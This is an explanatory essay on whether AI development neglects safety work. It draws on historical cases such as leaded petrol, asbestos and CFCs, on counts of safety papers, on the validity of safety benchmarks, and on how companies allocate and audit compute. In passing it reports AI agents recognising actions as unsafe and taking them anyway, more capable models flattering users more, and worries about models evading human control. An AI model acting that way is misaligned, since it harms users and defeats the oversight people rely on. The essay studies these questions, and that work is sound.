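# Whether AI development neglects its harms, and how to prepare for harms not yet foreseen

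## What the charge of neglect says, and the terms needed to judge it

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies and university laboratories do two kinds of work that draw on the same people, chips and money. Capability work is research and engineering that lets AI systems do more, or do it better or more cheaply. Safety work is research and engineering meant to prevent, detect or limit harm from those systems. Many researchers, some AI executives and much of the public think developers put too much effort into capability and neglect the harm that may follow. People have made similar complaints about fuels, minerals and refrigerants, and some of those complaints were right. A further difficulty with AI is that nobody knows what form advanced AI will take, so nobody can list all the harms that safety work should prevent.

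In late 2026 the best general-purpose AI models, called frontier models, write and repair software, prove new mathematical theorems and work as "agents", carrying out long jobs on a computer with little supervision. Developers also use them to help build their successors. Methods for making these models behave as intended, and for checking that they do, remain imperfect. In *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, Ortutay and Sanders (2026) wrote that the worry that powerful models could evade human control is no longer confined to science fiction. They noted that leaders of frontier AI companies themselves want a slowdown so that regulation can catch up. President Donald Trump has resisted a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage.

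Most Americans side with the executives on the pace of AI development. Labow (2026) reported in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* on a September 2026 survey of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a polling centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. In the survey, 64% said AI was developing too quickly, 8% said too slowly, and about a quarter said the pace was about right. Those who said "too quickly" included 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans.

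Answers to such questions can shift with the wording, so Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five random-sample surveys that asked in different ways. All five found more Americans negative about AI than positive. In the Pew Research Center's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. Pew's concerned share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, jumped to 52% in 2023, and has hardly moved since, although the models have improved greatly. Roser also cites a September 2026 poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival", a phrase that makes it easy to express concern.

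None of these poll questions was about how developers divide their effort between safety and other work. Someone who thinks AI is moving too fast may be worried about losing a job, paying more for electricity or human extinction, and may have no opinion on how many engineers should work on safety. The polls are therefore good evidence that the public wants caution, but rather poor evidence that developers neglect safety.

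### Three versions of the charge

People who accuse developers of neglect may mean any of three things, and the evidence for one does little for the others.

The weakest version of the charge is the imbalance claim, that capability work gets more resources than safety work. Counting papers, staff, money or compute (the processing done by AI chips) can settle it. The people counting have to agree on what counts as capability work and what counts as safety work, but they don't need a view on how much safety work would be enough.

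The shortfall claim is that safety work gets less than it should. A count alone cannot establish this. A hospital spends far more on treating patients than on fire protection, but that ratio doesn't show that it neglects fire safety. To judge that, one would check whether its alarms and exits meet the fire code. AI needs a similar standard, based on how bad the harm might be, how much further work would reduce it, and what else the money could buy. Neglect means spending less on preventing harm than a stated standard requires. If the hazard were bad enough, even an equal split between safety and other AI work could fall short.

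The danger claim is that the shortfall makes serious harm likely. It requires evidence that AI systems could cause the harm, that the missing safety work would have prevented it, and that nothing else, such as a regulator, a cautious customer or a technical failure, would prevent the harm first. A developer might fall below any reasonable standard for years without causing serious harm. The relevant evidence includes incidents, tests of models and forecasts, but payroll figures add very little.

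Public argument tends to confuse these. A critic cites a spending ratio and concludes that catastrophe is coming, while a defender argues that catastrophe is unlikely and concludes that the budget is adequate. Neither addresses the standard for judging how much spending is enough, which is where most of the disagreement ought to be.

### What counts as safety work

Even the claim of imbalance is hard to assess, because a single piece of work can serve both capability and safety. Some cases are clear. Training a model on more text and code so that it writes better software is capability work. Anomaly detection, which flags inputs unlike the system's training data so that a person can take over, is safety work.

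Training from human ratings is much harder to classify. People compare a model's answers and mark the better one. Engineers train a second model to predict those choices, then adjust the first until its answers score well with the second. The method made models less prone to abusive or dangerous replies. It also made them far better at following instructions, which is a large part of what makes a chatbot worth paying for. This is an example of spillover, in which safety work also improves capability, or capability work also improves safety. A fair-minded person could count the cost of that training as spending on safety, on capability, or half on each.

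One way to handle spillover is to measure it. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), a paper on reducing catastrophic risk from AI, calls spillover "capabilities externalities" and recommends judging a method by whether it improves the balance between safety and capability. In anomaly detection, for example, models that are more accurate at their ordinary task also tend to be better at spotting anomalies, so a higher anomaly-detection score may only reflect a better model. But the paper's comparison shows that researchers can raise this score without simply raising accuracy, and the gain that accuracy doesn't explain is the part to credit to safety.

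Without such a test, labels are easy to abuse. *Safetywashing* (2024) is named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress. It attributes the practice to public relations, grant applications written to please funders, and the habit of treating whatever a safety team publishes as safety work. A more capable model may give more truthful answers, for instance, but the same improvement may make it more useful to somebody planning an attack. The paper therefore argues that developers should claim safety progress only where safety has improved distinctly from capability. That rule is sensible for advertising but probably too strict for counting safety work, since work that also adds a lot of capability can still prevent harm.

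### Harms listed, listable and unlistable

Which harms developers can fairly be blamed for depends on what they could have known. Older technologies caused some harms that people predicted, some that they could have predicted but did not, and some that nobody at the time could have predicted.

Leaded petrol is the clearest case of a listed harm. In the early 1920s General Motors wanted an additive to stop its engines knocking, and its chief chemist, Thomas Midgley, chose a lead compound. Needleman and Gee recount what followed in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*. In 1922 a chemistry professor warned the US Public Health Service that lead dust would hang over busy streets. When the Surgeon General asked the company about this, Midgley replied that it had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data, and he predicted that the average street would be free of detectable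 lead. Within a few years about a dozen workers who made the additive had died. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson foresaw that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the government noticed. The United States and Europe took 50 to 70 years to phase it out.

Asbestos is closer to a harm that people could have listed but did not. A British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported lung injuries from the dust in 1898. Gee and Greenberg write in *Asbestos* that a London doctor told a government inquiry in 1906 about a patient who said that all nine of his former workmates had died at around thirty. Nobody checked the story or examined the surviving workers, and the inquiry did not list asbestos as a cause of industrial disease. Two inspectors studied 363 asbestos workers and reported in 1930 that a quarter had the lung disease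 asbestosis, including two thirds of those with twenty years in the trade. The rules that followed in 1931 covered only parts of manufacturing. They did not cover people who used the material, such as insulation workers, and a study in the 1960s found asbestosis in 339 of 392 workers with long exposure.

*Too little too late*, a history of the 1931 regulations, rejects the accusation that officials were slow to act. It argues that there was no compelling evidence against asbestos until the late 1920s, and that the case against the inspectors relies on hindsight. It may well be right about the evidence, but we would also expect little evidence if nobody tried to collect it, and Deane's report gave a reason to try.

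Damage to the ozone layer is the best example of a harm nobody could have listed at first. In the 1930s a team again led by Midgley turned the gases responsible, chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), into an industrial product. They were prized as refrigerants because they were stable, non-toxic and non-flammable. Schummer (2020), in *The Chemical Prediction of Stratospheric Ozone Depletion*, shows that chemists could not predict the damage until they had a detector sensitive to a few parts in a trillion, measurements showing that the gases were building up across the globe, and laboratory data on how chlorine destroys ozone. They had all of this by 1973. Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland then predicted the damage in four months, working entirely from published results. By the time they began, the harm could already have been listed, but nobody had looked for it.

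A harm is foreseeable if a competent search using the knowledge available at the time would list it, and unforeseen if nobody did list it. In 1973, ozone depletion was both. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of a century of such cases, instead uses "risk" where people know the possible harms and their probabilities, "uncertainty" where they know only the harms, and "ignorance" where they know neither. Its "ignorance" therefore includes both harms that a search would have found and harms that no search could have found.

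Judging neglect requires keeping these kinds of harm separate, because their remedies differ. A harm already listed calls for action. One that could be listed but hasn't been calls for money and people to look for it, repeatedly, since the list of what can be known keeps growing. Developers can only prepare in general ways for a harm that nobody could yet list. The European Environment Agency suggests long-term monitoring, a variety of technologies instead of a monopoly, and attention to warning properties such as persistence. Persistence can be a useful warning even when the harm itself can't be foreseen. Nobody in 1935 could have described the ozone hole, but a chemist could have asked where a gas that hardly ever breaks down would end up.

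### Collingridge's dilemma

The CFC story also fits a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). To avoid a technology's bad effects, people have to know about them while they can still change the technology, and Collingridge thought this seldom happens. Early on, the technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its effects to justify changing it, and "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

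Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 people could easily have changed how cars were designed and used, but could not have predicted the air pollution. Today people can measure the pollution, but so much else depends on cars that changing them means changing many other things too. Keeping a technology in the laboratory for longer does not solve this problem. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, points out that a technology's effects typically become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into economic life.

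The dilemma has limits. Governments banned CFCs worldwide once they understood the damage, so late control can work. Leaded petrol does not fit the dilemma at all, because the warnings came before the world had committed itself to using it. The companies went ahead anyway, which shows that a society can have both the knowledge and the means to control a technology and still not use them.

Collingridge did not expect better forecasting to help. He advised people to assume they would be wrong and to prefer decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply, do little damage in the meantime and cost little to undo. In practice, this meant keeping several technical options open, moving in small steps, choosing systems that tolerate error, and continuing to monitor a technology after its adoption. According to Genus and Stirling, he was wary of technologies with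 long lead times, large units, high capital costs and specialised infrastructure, such as nuclear power. He also wanted more criticism of experts, partly because one dominant authority's findings in the 1930s had fixed a mistaken limit for safe exposure to lead.

Frontier AI does well on some items of that checklist and badly on others. A company can withdraw or retrain a model far faster than a country can replace its cars. But data centres are large, expensive and specialised, and no one can recall a model once its working files have been copied around the world. Collingridge also held that competition between firms or countries narrows the options anyone is willing to consider. Trump's argument about China is an example of that pressure, whatever its merits.

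Croy makes the most damaging criticism of the advice. Keeping mistakes correctable takes money and time, and a developer has to decide how much to spend. That depends on how frequent and severe the mistakes will be, which Collingridge says nobody can predict. In 1908 nobody could have set a sensible budget for monitoring car exhaust. A faster, less flexible route may also be more reasonable when a problem is urgent, as in Croy's example of the search for a cure for AIDS. Croy's own answer is that ignorance comes in degrees. People could say much more about the electric car in 1990 than about the petrol car in 1908, so some prediction is usually possible, and developers should include at least some easily reversible options among those they pursue. This seems right, and it means that developers still need forecasting.

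The main objection to the charge of neglect is that delay also harms people. If AI brings forward a treatment for a fatal disease, people the treatment would have saved die in each year of delay. On this view, a society can neglect harm by moving too slowly as well as too fast. Even the European Environment Agency accepts that excessive precaution sacrifices innovation and lines of research. Its book *Late Lessons from Early Warnings* can't show how often early warnings prove false, because it focuses on cases where action came too late.

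CFCs show the force of the objection. The refrigerants they replaced could catch fire, explode or poison people when they leaked, so banning CFCs on a hunch in 1935 would have left households with those dangers for decades. Leaded petrol had no such defence, because experts of the day judged an alcohol additive just as effective and cleaner. The harm done by caution therefore depends heavily on what people would have used instead. People disagree about the value of faster AI progress, but anyone who claims that too little safety work is being done has to weigh the deaths caused by delay against those caused by haste.

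## Counting research papers on safety and harm

The easiest way to test the imbalance claim is to count research papers, because they are public and dated, and their purpose is usually clear from their abstracts. Paper counts are a poor measure of spending, though, since a paper by two students counts as much as one that used thousands of chips for a month.

### The conference count

For a 2026 count, researchers used all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences, had accepted since 2019. These conferences accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. The count leaves out workshop papers, preprints, company reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears.

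The researchers defined safety research narrowly, as work on frontier models and on misalignment, which means AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Papers on truthfulness, reliability and explanation went into a second class, papers on ethics and fairness into a third, and everything else into a fourth class for general capabilities. The researchers used a language model to classify each paper by its title and abstract, and then to sort the safety papers into 17 subfields.

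By this count, 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, were about safety. The share rose from 0.3% (9 papers) in 2019 to 8.3% (999 papers) in 2026, with the rise particularly fast between 2023 and 2024. The 2026 count does not yet include NeurIPS. The other 92% of papers in 2026 include ethics and reliability papers as well as capability work. Because there were only four classes, "general capabilities" also includes papers that fit none of them well, such as those on learning theory or protein modelling.

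A language model's labels may be unreliable. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, ran a similar count with more checking. They classified 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025, adding venues for language research and AI ethics. A first pass kept any paper that might be about safety or ethics. A second, closer pass dropped those that mentioned the concern only in passing, cutting the number of safety papers from 3,172 to 2,182.

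They then had a language model from a different developer repeat both passes on samples. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first pass and 85% in the second. The 85% partly reflects chance, because most papers pass the second test and even two careless judges would often agree. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this (0 is chance, 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.89 for the first pass and 0.46 for the second. One of the two researchers reviewed the 131 labels on which the models disagreed and sided with the original label 96 times.

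The exact totals are therefore uncertain, but errors of this size could hardly produce the rise that Silva and Oduro report, from 0.5% of papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Both counts could still contain the same errors, since both relied on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and neither used any text beyond the abstract.

The two counts also agree fairly well on what safety researchers study. The table leaves out the smaller subfields.

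| Subfield | Three conferences, 2019–2026 | Silva and Oduro, ten conferences, 2020–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 657 | 761 |
| Alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) | 457 | 398 |
| Adversarial robustness (resisting inputs designed to cause errors) | 298 | 127 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 286 | 422 |
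| Safeguards | 199 | 124 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising work that people struggle to check) | 164 | 113 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 55 | 11 |
| Monitoring | 53 | 18 |
| Scheming and deception | 34 | 14 |
| Control (limiting the damage an untrusted model could do) | 9 | 2 |
| Biological risk | 3 | 1 |
| All safety papers | 2,328 | 2,182 |

Few safety papers deal explicitly with the dangers that dominate public debate about advanced AI. Silva and Oduro counted 28 papers on control, scheming, dangerous capabilities and biological risk combined, or 1.3% of safety research. That probably understates the effort, because work on interpretability and red-teaming is also relevant to these dangers, and companies and government institutes publish much of their testing for dangerous capabilities in their own reports.

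The three-conference count also included a full-text search of safety papers for a list of known safety organisations, training programmes and funders. The search linked 5 of the 9 safety papers from 2019 to at least one of these, compared with 150 of the 954 papers from 2026 whose text could be retrieved. It missed perhaps a tenth of affiliations, and any organisation not on the list, but most of the growth has clearly come from outside the dedicated safety groups. Mainstream researchers may now take safety seriously, or they may be attaching a fashionable label to work they would have done anyway. It is hard to distinguish these explanations using titles and abstracts.

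### Why other counts give different shares

*Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, gives a lower figure than the conference counts. It puts safety at about 2% of all AI research, with some 45,000 safety articles between 2018 and 2023. It also uses a different pool of papers, a different definition of safety and different dates.

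ETO searched a collection of hundreds of millions of scholarly articles for those with English titles and abstracts. This includes work on AI for crops, hospital scans and many other uses where safety is seldom the subject, which lowers the share of safety papers. ETO's broad definition of safety research raises the share. It tried to include everything "in the ballpark" of safety and security, using a trained classifier that sometimes includes articles that don't belong. The data stop in 2023, just before the jump.

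The dates seem to matter most. Silva and Oduro's narrow definition gives 1.5% of conference papers for 2023 alone, close to ETO's 2%, but 4.0% for 2024. The 2% figure is therefore badly out of date as a description of the field today. ETO's newer tables, which cover 2019 to 2024, don't give safety's share of AI research, but they show that the number of safety articles with American authors grew by 66% and the number with Chinese authors by 365%. Safety articles were also cited more than AI articles overall, with an average of 28 citations against 16 in the data to 2023.

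A bigger question is whether research on AI ethics belongs in the count. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, searched 102,329 papers from twelve venues for work on safety and ethics. They found 2,874 papers on safety alone, 2,959 on ethics alone and 609 on both. In their terms, safety research covers robustness, misalignment and extinction, while ethics research covers discrimination, accountability and harms already happening. Most collaborations (83%) are between researchers in the same field.

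If safety work covers every kind of harm from AI, both belong in the count. Silva and Oduro's figures for 2025 then give 2,495 papers out of 20,160, or about one in eight, roughly double the share for safety alone. The claim of imbalance holds under all of these definitions, though it is much weaker than it was in 2019. The choice of definition changes the share about as much as a year or two of growth does.

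### What AI companies publish

University researchers write many of these papers, but the charge of neglect is mainly against companies. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (January 2026) covered 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's publications index. It used a language model to classify each piece as safety-related or not by its title, then fitted a smoothed curve to show how the safety share of each company's output changed over time. OpenAI's share rose, DeepMind's rose slightly, and Anthropic's fell steadily despite its reputation for putting safety first.

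The result is weak evidence about effort. The samples are small, and the margins of error for the three companies overlap or nearly do. Anthropic posts much of its safety research on a separate alignment site, which the analysis did not cover. DeepMind's index includes a lot of science unrelated to its chatbots. The three companies also publish in such different forms that their publication counts are hardly comparable.

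The deeper problem with counting papers is that companies choose what to publish. Methods that improve a frontier model are trade secrets, while publishing safety research often helps a company's reputation and does it little commercial harm. Suppose a company writes 90 capability papers and 10 safety papers a year, then starts withholding 70 of the capability papers. Safety's share of its publications rises from 10% to 33%, even though the company is doing the same research as before.

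Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 papers on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) from five large companies and six American universities. Published output fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind, which may be holding research back for competitive reasons. Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities', but this difference does not establish that companies care more about safety. The chips and staff time devoted to safety would be a much more direct measure of whether AI development neglects its harms, though they are harder to observe than papers.

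### Which harms the papers discuss

Until recently, influential papers hardly mentioned harm. Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022) read the 100 most cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS for 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019 for their study *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*. One paper discussed possible negative effects, another mentioned that there might be some, and the other 98 did not mention them. Of the 100 papers, 96 presented performance as a virtue of the work.

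The sample may overstate how rarely papers discuss harms, because the most cited papers tend to describe general methods, which have no obvious victim. The sample is also dated. NeurIPS began asking authors for broader impact statements in 2020, and papers devoted to safety or ethics have multiplied since, but large gaps remain in which harms they cover.

Silva and Oduro checked whether each abstract mentioned any harm that AI does to people or social groups, even in a single sentence. They found such a mention in 11.3% of safety papers and 77.8% of ethics papers, and the share of safety papers barely changed as the field grew. Nearly all safety papers (94%) relied on automated scores. About 1% studied people, and even fewer studied systems in use.

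A mention of catastrophic risk or of "harmful content" did not count by itself toward the 11.3%, so a paper on preventing an AI system from escaping human control could score zero even though its whole purpose is to protect people. The figure shows that safety researchers describe what models do and seldom say who gets hurt, but it doesn't show that they are indifferent to harm.

Still, the narrowness is a drawback, and race is the clearest example. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race at all, and none makes it central. This is partly because the classification rules put most work on social bias in the ethics class. But Silva and Oduro coded the wording of the abstracts separately, and only 3 of the 254 papers focused on race describe the harm in safety terms. Several of the others found that filters for toxic language disadvantage speakers of African American English. In those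 cases a safety measure itself does harm, and the people who noticed mostly published as ethics researchers.

Harms that emerge only after release also get little attention. Strauss and colleagues searched their sample of papers for work on medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion, copyright and other high-risk areas. This work made up 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers. After adjusting for shared authorship, they found 8 company papers and 53 university papers on misinformation, and 6 company papers and 16 university papers on behavioural risks such as flattery and persuasion. None of the behavioural papers dealt with addiction or with users who form relationships with a chatbot, although families had already sued one company over bots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

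Their keyword search was crude. For medicine it used words such as "hospital" and "clinician", so it would have missed a paper that mentioned only patients and diagnoses. The true shares are therefore probably higher, but the search would have had to miss most of the relevant papers for the 4% to conceal a major research effort. Strauss and colleagues attribute the low shares to commercial incentives and a preoccupation with extinction. Access to data must also matter, because the companies hold the records of how people use their products and outsiders mostly can't see them.

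### Whether safety scores measure safety

A paper can be about safety and still do little to improve it. Many safety papers report progress on a benchmark, a standard test that scores each model, but work to make models more capable may be enough to raise that score.

Ren and colleagues tested for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen capability benchmarks, in subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge, and put them on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most across the models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used its value for each model as that model's capability score. Finally, they calculated the correlation between the models' ranking on this score and their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means the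 same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order.

Scores on about half the safety benchmarks largely tracked the models' capability. The correlation with capability was 0.82 for ETHICS, which tests moral knowledge, and 0.81 for TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. For comparison, capability benchmarks correlate with each other at about 0.68 on average. Scores on tests of social bias and of resistance to "jailbreaks", prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards, did not track capability. More capable models did worse on some tests, because they flattered users more (correlation −0.67) and contained more knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon (−0.88).

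Sometimes the choice of formula decides the matter. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it claims 70% confidence. One common measure, the Brier score, correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, correlated at only 0.20. The Brier score can be split into two parts:

E[(p − c)²] + E[p(1 − p)]

Here c is the confidence the model states, p is how often it is right when it states that confidence, and E is the average over all answers. The first part is calibration error. The second part shrinks as a model becomes highly accurate, even if it judges its own confidence badly. A developer could therefore report a better Brier score as a safety gain when the model had only learned more facts.

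Later studies of agents found a weaker link between safety and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined models are to take harmful actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular ranking of chatbots. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks, several of which gave early signs that more capable models are easier to attack or misbehave more. Agents also often recognised that an action was unsafe and took it anyway. This fits *Safetywashing*, which found that scores on tests of moral knowledge rose with capability but scores on tests of behaviour did not.

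A score that doesn't track capability may still be a bad measure of safety. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models on four agent-safety benchmarks. In one, R-Judge, models judge whether records of an agent's actions are unsafe. A program that always answered "unsafe" would get a higher headline score than 5 of the 21 models with usable results. Another, AgentHarm, gives agents harmful tasks and counts failed attempts as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small and fairly weak model, scored as the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, but on R-Judge it recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. It may have scored well on AgentHarm partly because it wasn't capable of completing the tasks.

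Wang and colleagues also show that correlations based on only a few models can be unreliable. With seven models, scores on AgentHarm and R-Judge seemed to have a strong negative correlation (−0.64), but with 18 models there was almost none (+0.02). Correlations of 0.8 across 26 models, like the highest in *Safetywashing*, are much more reliable than the weak ones, although those models are now old.

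This does not justify halving the count of safety papers. Ren and colleagues tested benchmarks rather than papers, and they did not test transparency research, which is close to interpretability, the largest subfield. A benchmark whose scores rise with capability may also measure something valuable, but working on it is a poor use of scarce safety researchers, since bigger models will probably fix the problem without them.

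Nearly all these benchmarks test for harms that somebody had already listed. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 of them. Of these, 170 test only for known risks with prepared triggers, such as a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, and another 33 search for new examples of a known kind of failure. Only 2 look for behaviour that nobody had anticipated. One uses tests written by a language model, and the other records what happens when several models interact.

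## Counting compute, money and staff inside AI companies

It is harder for a company to allocate compute, money and staff time for show than to publish papers for show, because it has to give up other uses of those resources. A chip running a safety experiment can't train the next model or process customer requests at the same time.

Compute is easier to measure well than money or staff. Every job in a data centre runs on particular chips for a particular time, so a company can add up chip-hours by project. Anthropic calls compute "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*).

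Money is harder to count because company accounts don't normally separate safety from capability. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan cites one frontier developer's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending went on something other than serving paying customers. That figure doesn't show how research spending was divided between safety and capability.

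Staff counts have the same spillover problem, since an engineer who trains a model both to follow instructions and to refuse dangerous requests counts as both capabilities and safety staff. Headcount is also becoming a worse measure of effort as AI takes over more of the research. Anthropic estimates that its Claude models led about 26% of its AI research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. Five people directing many AI agents may now do more safety research than fifty people did two years ago.

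### One week at Anthropic

The best available figure for any company comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. About 6% of the compute Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and July 20 went to safety research, IT之家 reports. In the part of Anthropic's research that AI itself carries out, the safety share was about 12%.

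The 6% figure uses a strict definition of safety work. Anthropic left out any work that advances both capability and safety, so training from human ratings, for example, would not count. It also left out the compute that runs its safety classifiers, the smaller models that check for dangerous use. Both exclusions lower the figure. The calculation does not cover the compute used to serve customers, so 6% is a share of research compute, not of all Anthropic's compute.

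Anthropic adds that safety research usually needs much less compute than training a frontier model, so safety's share of compute doesn't directly measure the company's overall safety effort. This is probably right, though the argument also suits the company. A researcher can spend a month working out why a model lied in one conversation while using very few chips. The 12% figure also supports the argument, since safety's share doubles when the count covers only research done by AI, which presumably leaves out the largest training runs.

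A single week is a small sample. Suppose a company's research uses 100 units of compute in a week, of which 6 go to safety and 50 to one large training run. When the run ends and its chips go to customers, safety's share of research rises from 6% to 12%, although the safety work has not changed. Such swings can easily happen at Anthropic, whose stock market filing describes its compute as "a single, fungible pool", as Gan notes. Anthropic also chose the week, wrote the definitions and did the counting. It calls the measurements a prototype and plans to let outside evaluators from several organisations check them.

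With those cautions, the disclosure supports the imbalance claim for one company, Anthropic. The work it classified as purely safety research got about one sixteenth as much compute as the rest of its research. The rest includes an unknown amount of mixed work, so the true ratio is less lopsided, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

### The other companies, and OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the leading Chinese developers appear to have published no comparable figure. Outside groups grade several of these companies on their safety practices, but mainly by their policies and disclosures, because the groups can't see how the companies use their compute. These developers may spend a smaller share than Anthropic, which has built its reputation on safety, but there are no data to confirm it.

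In July 2023 OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over the next four years, to a new "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team's goal was to work out in that time how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. Sutskever and Leike both left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team and moved its remaining members to other groups. Leike wrote on leaving that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute. *Fortune* reported the same month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never delivered the 20% and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. OpenAI has published no figures that would show whether the team received the 20%.

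The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. A fifth of the compute "over four years" might mean a fifth of the chips running for all four years, or a fifth of one year's output spread across four. The base was also fixed at what OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, while its compute was growing about fourfold a year, so OpenAI could have kept the pledge even as safety's share of its compute fell sharply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s (a widely used Nvidia chip) at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. A fifth of the 2023 stock is 20,000 chips, or about 1.2% of what OpenAI had two years later. "Secured" may have included chips on order, but even a fifth of everything OpenAI had at the end of 2024 would have been less than 5% of its compute a year later.

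The episode also suggests that refusing safety researchers' requests for compute is a better sign of shortage than any percentage. A low share is harmless if safety work needs few chips and these requests are granted, but it holds the work back if teams have to wait for chips. No company reports such refusals, though doing so would take little effort.

### How to log and audit compute

In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, describe how companies could publish such figures in a form that outsiders could trust. They mainly want to slow capability work, and the measurements would let a company prove it has slowed. The same records would also let outsiders test the charge of neglect.

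A company would begin by logging every job its chips run. Each entry lists the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the dates and who started the job. For research jobs, the log also records the code and data used, and any other jobs or AI agents the job started. For customer use, it records the model, the amount of text processed and whether any of that text is later used for training. It also includes the transcript, unless the company has agreed not to retain the customer's data.

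The company then converts all the chip-hours to a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Without this step, a company that gave its safety researchers old, slow chips would overstate safety's share of compute. Next, AI and human reviewers classify each job as capability work or not. Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. Finally, the company estimates how much of its compute was idle because of breakdowns, spare machines or new equipment not yet in service.

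They illustrate the result with an invented company.

| Use of compute | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Classifiers that check for misuse | 4% |
| Serving customers, not used for training | 19% |
| Serving customers, later used for training | 2% |
| Idle | 7% |

If all the "other research" is safety research, safety takes 4% of the company's compute. Its share of research compute is larger:

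4 / (64 + 4) = 5.9%

Adding the classifiers to both sides nearly doubles it:

(4 + 4) / (64 + 4 + 4) = 11.1%

The same company could therefore truthfully announce, in the same fortnight, that it devotes 4%, 6% or 11% of its compute to safety. The 6% is closest in definition to Anthropic's 6%, which also leaves out classifiers and mixed work, but the example is made up, so the match isn't evidence of anything. The 11% is not comparable with Anthropic's 12%, which covers research done by AI and is unrelated to classifiers.

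The assumption about "other research" could be wrong in either direction. The category includes any research that does little for capability, whether or not it improves safety, but excludes safety research that also helps capability, which is counted in the 64%.

Under the proposal, the company would publish its breakdown about every two weeks, along with its methods, chip conversion rates and estimated errors. It would also describe perhaps 30 non-capability projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. An outside auditor would check the whole disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish through a channel where misreporting carries a penalty. They suggest starting with the frontier safety framework, the statement of safeguards that California's SB 53 requires of large developers, and moving later to financial reports. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute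 Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that such a system lets a company credibly show competitors and the public what it is doing, which even an honest company can now only assert.

### How a company could game the count

The obvious way to inflate the share of work counted as safety is to relabel other projects. A team improving a model's ability to find security flaws could describe its work as defensive research, and might even believe it. Dean and Larsen stress that the count can be wrong even if nobody lies. Once managers have a target for the safety share, borderline projects tend to end up counted as safety work.

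The random sample gives some protection. If a tenth of the compute labelled as non-capability work really belongs to capability projects, the chance that at least one of them turns up among 30 draws is

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

If only 2% is mislabelled, the chance falls to about 45% in any one report, though the company would face the same risk again two weeks later. This assumes that a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from its description, which is doubtful for a project like the security research above.

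Dean and Larsen's other main worry is compute that the log leaves out. A company might run capability experiments on a partner's or contractor's chips, which appear nowhere in its own records. It could also pass research off as serving customers. If it trains its next model on answers generated for customers, or on paraphrases of them, some of the compute used to make training data is counted as compute for serving customers, which is why the example lists that 2% separately. Executives could also lie, or staff could hide work from them.

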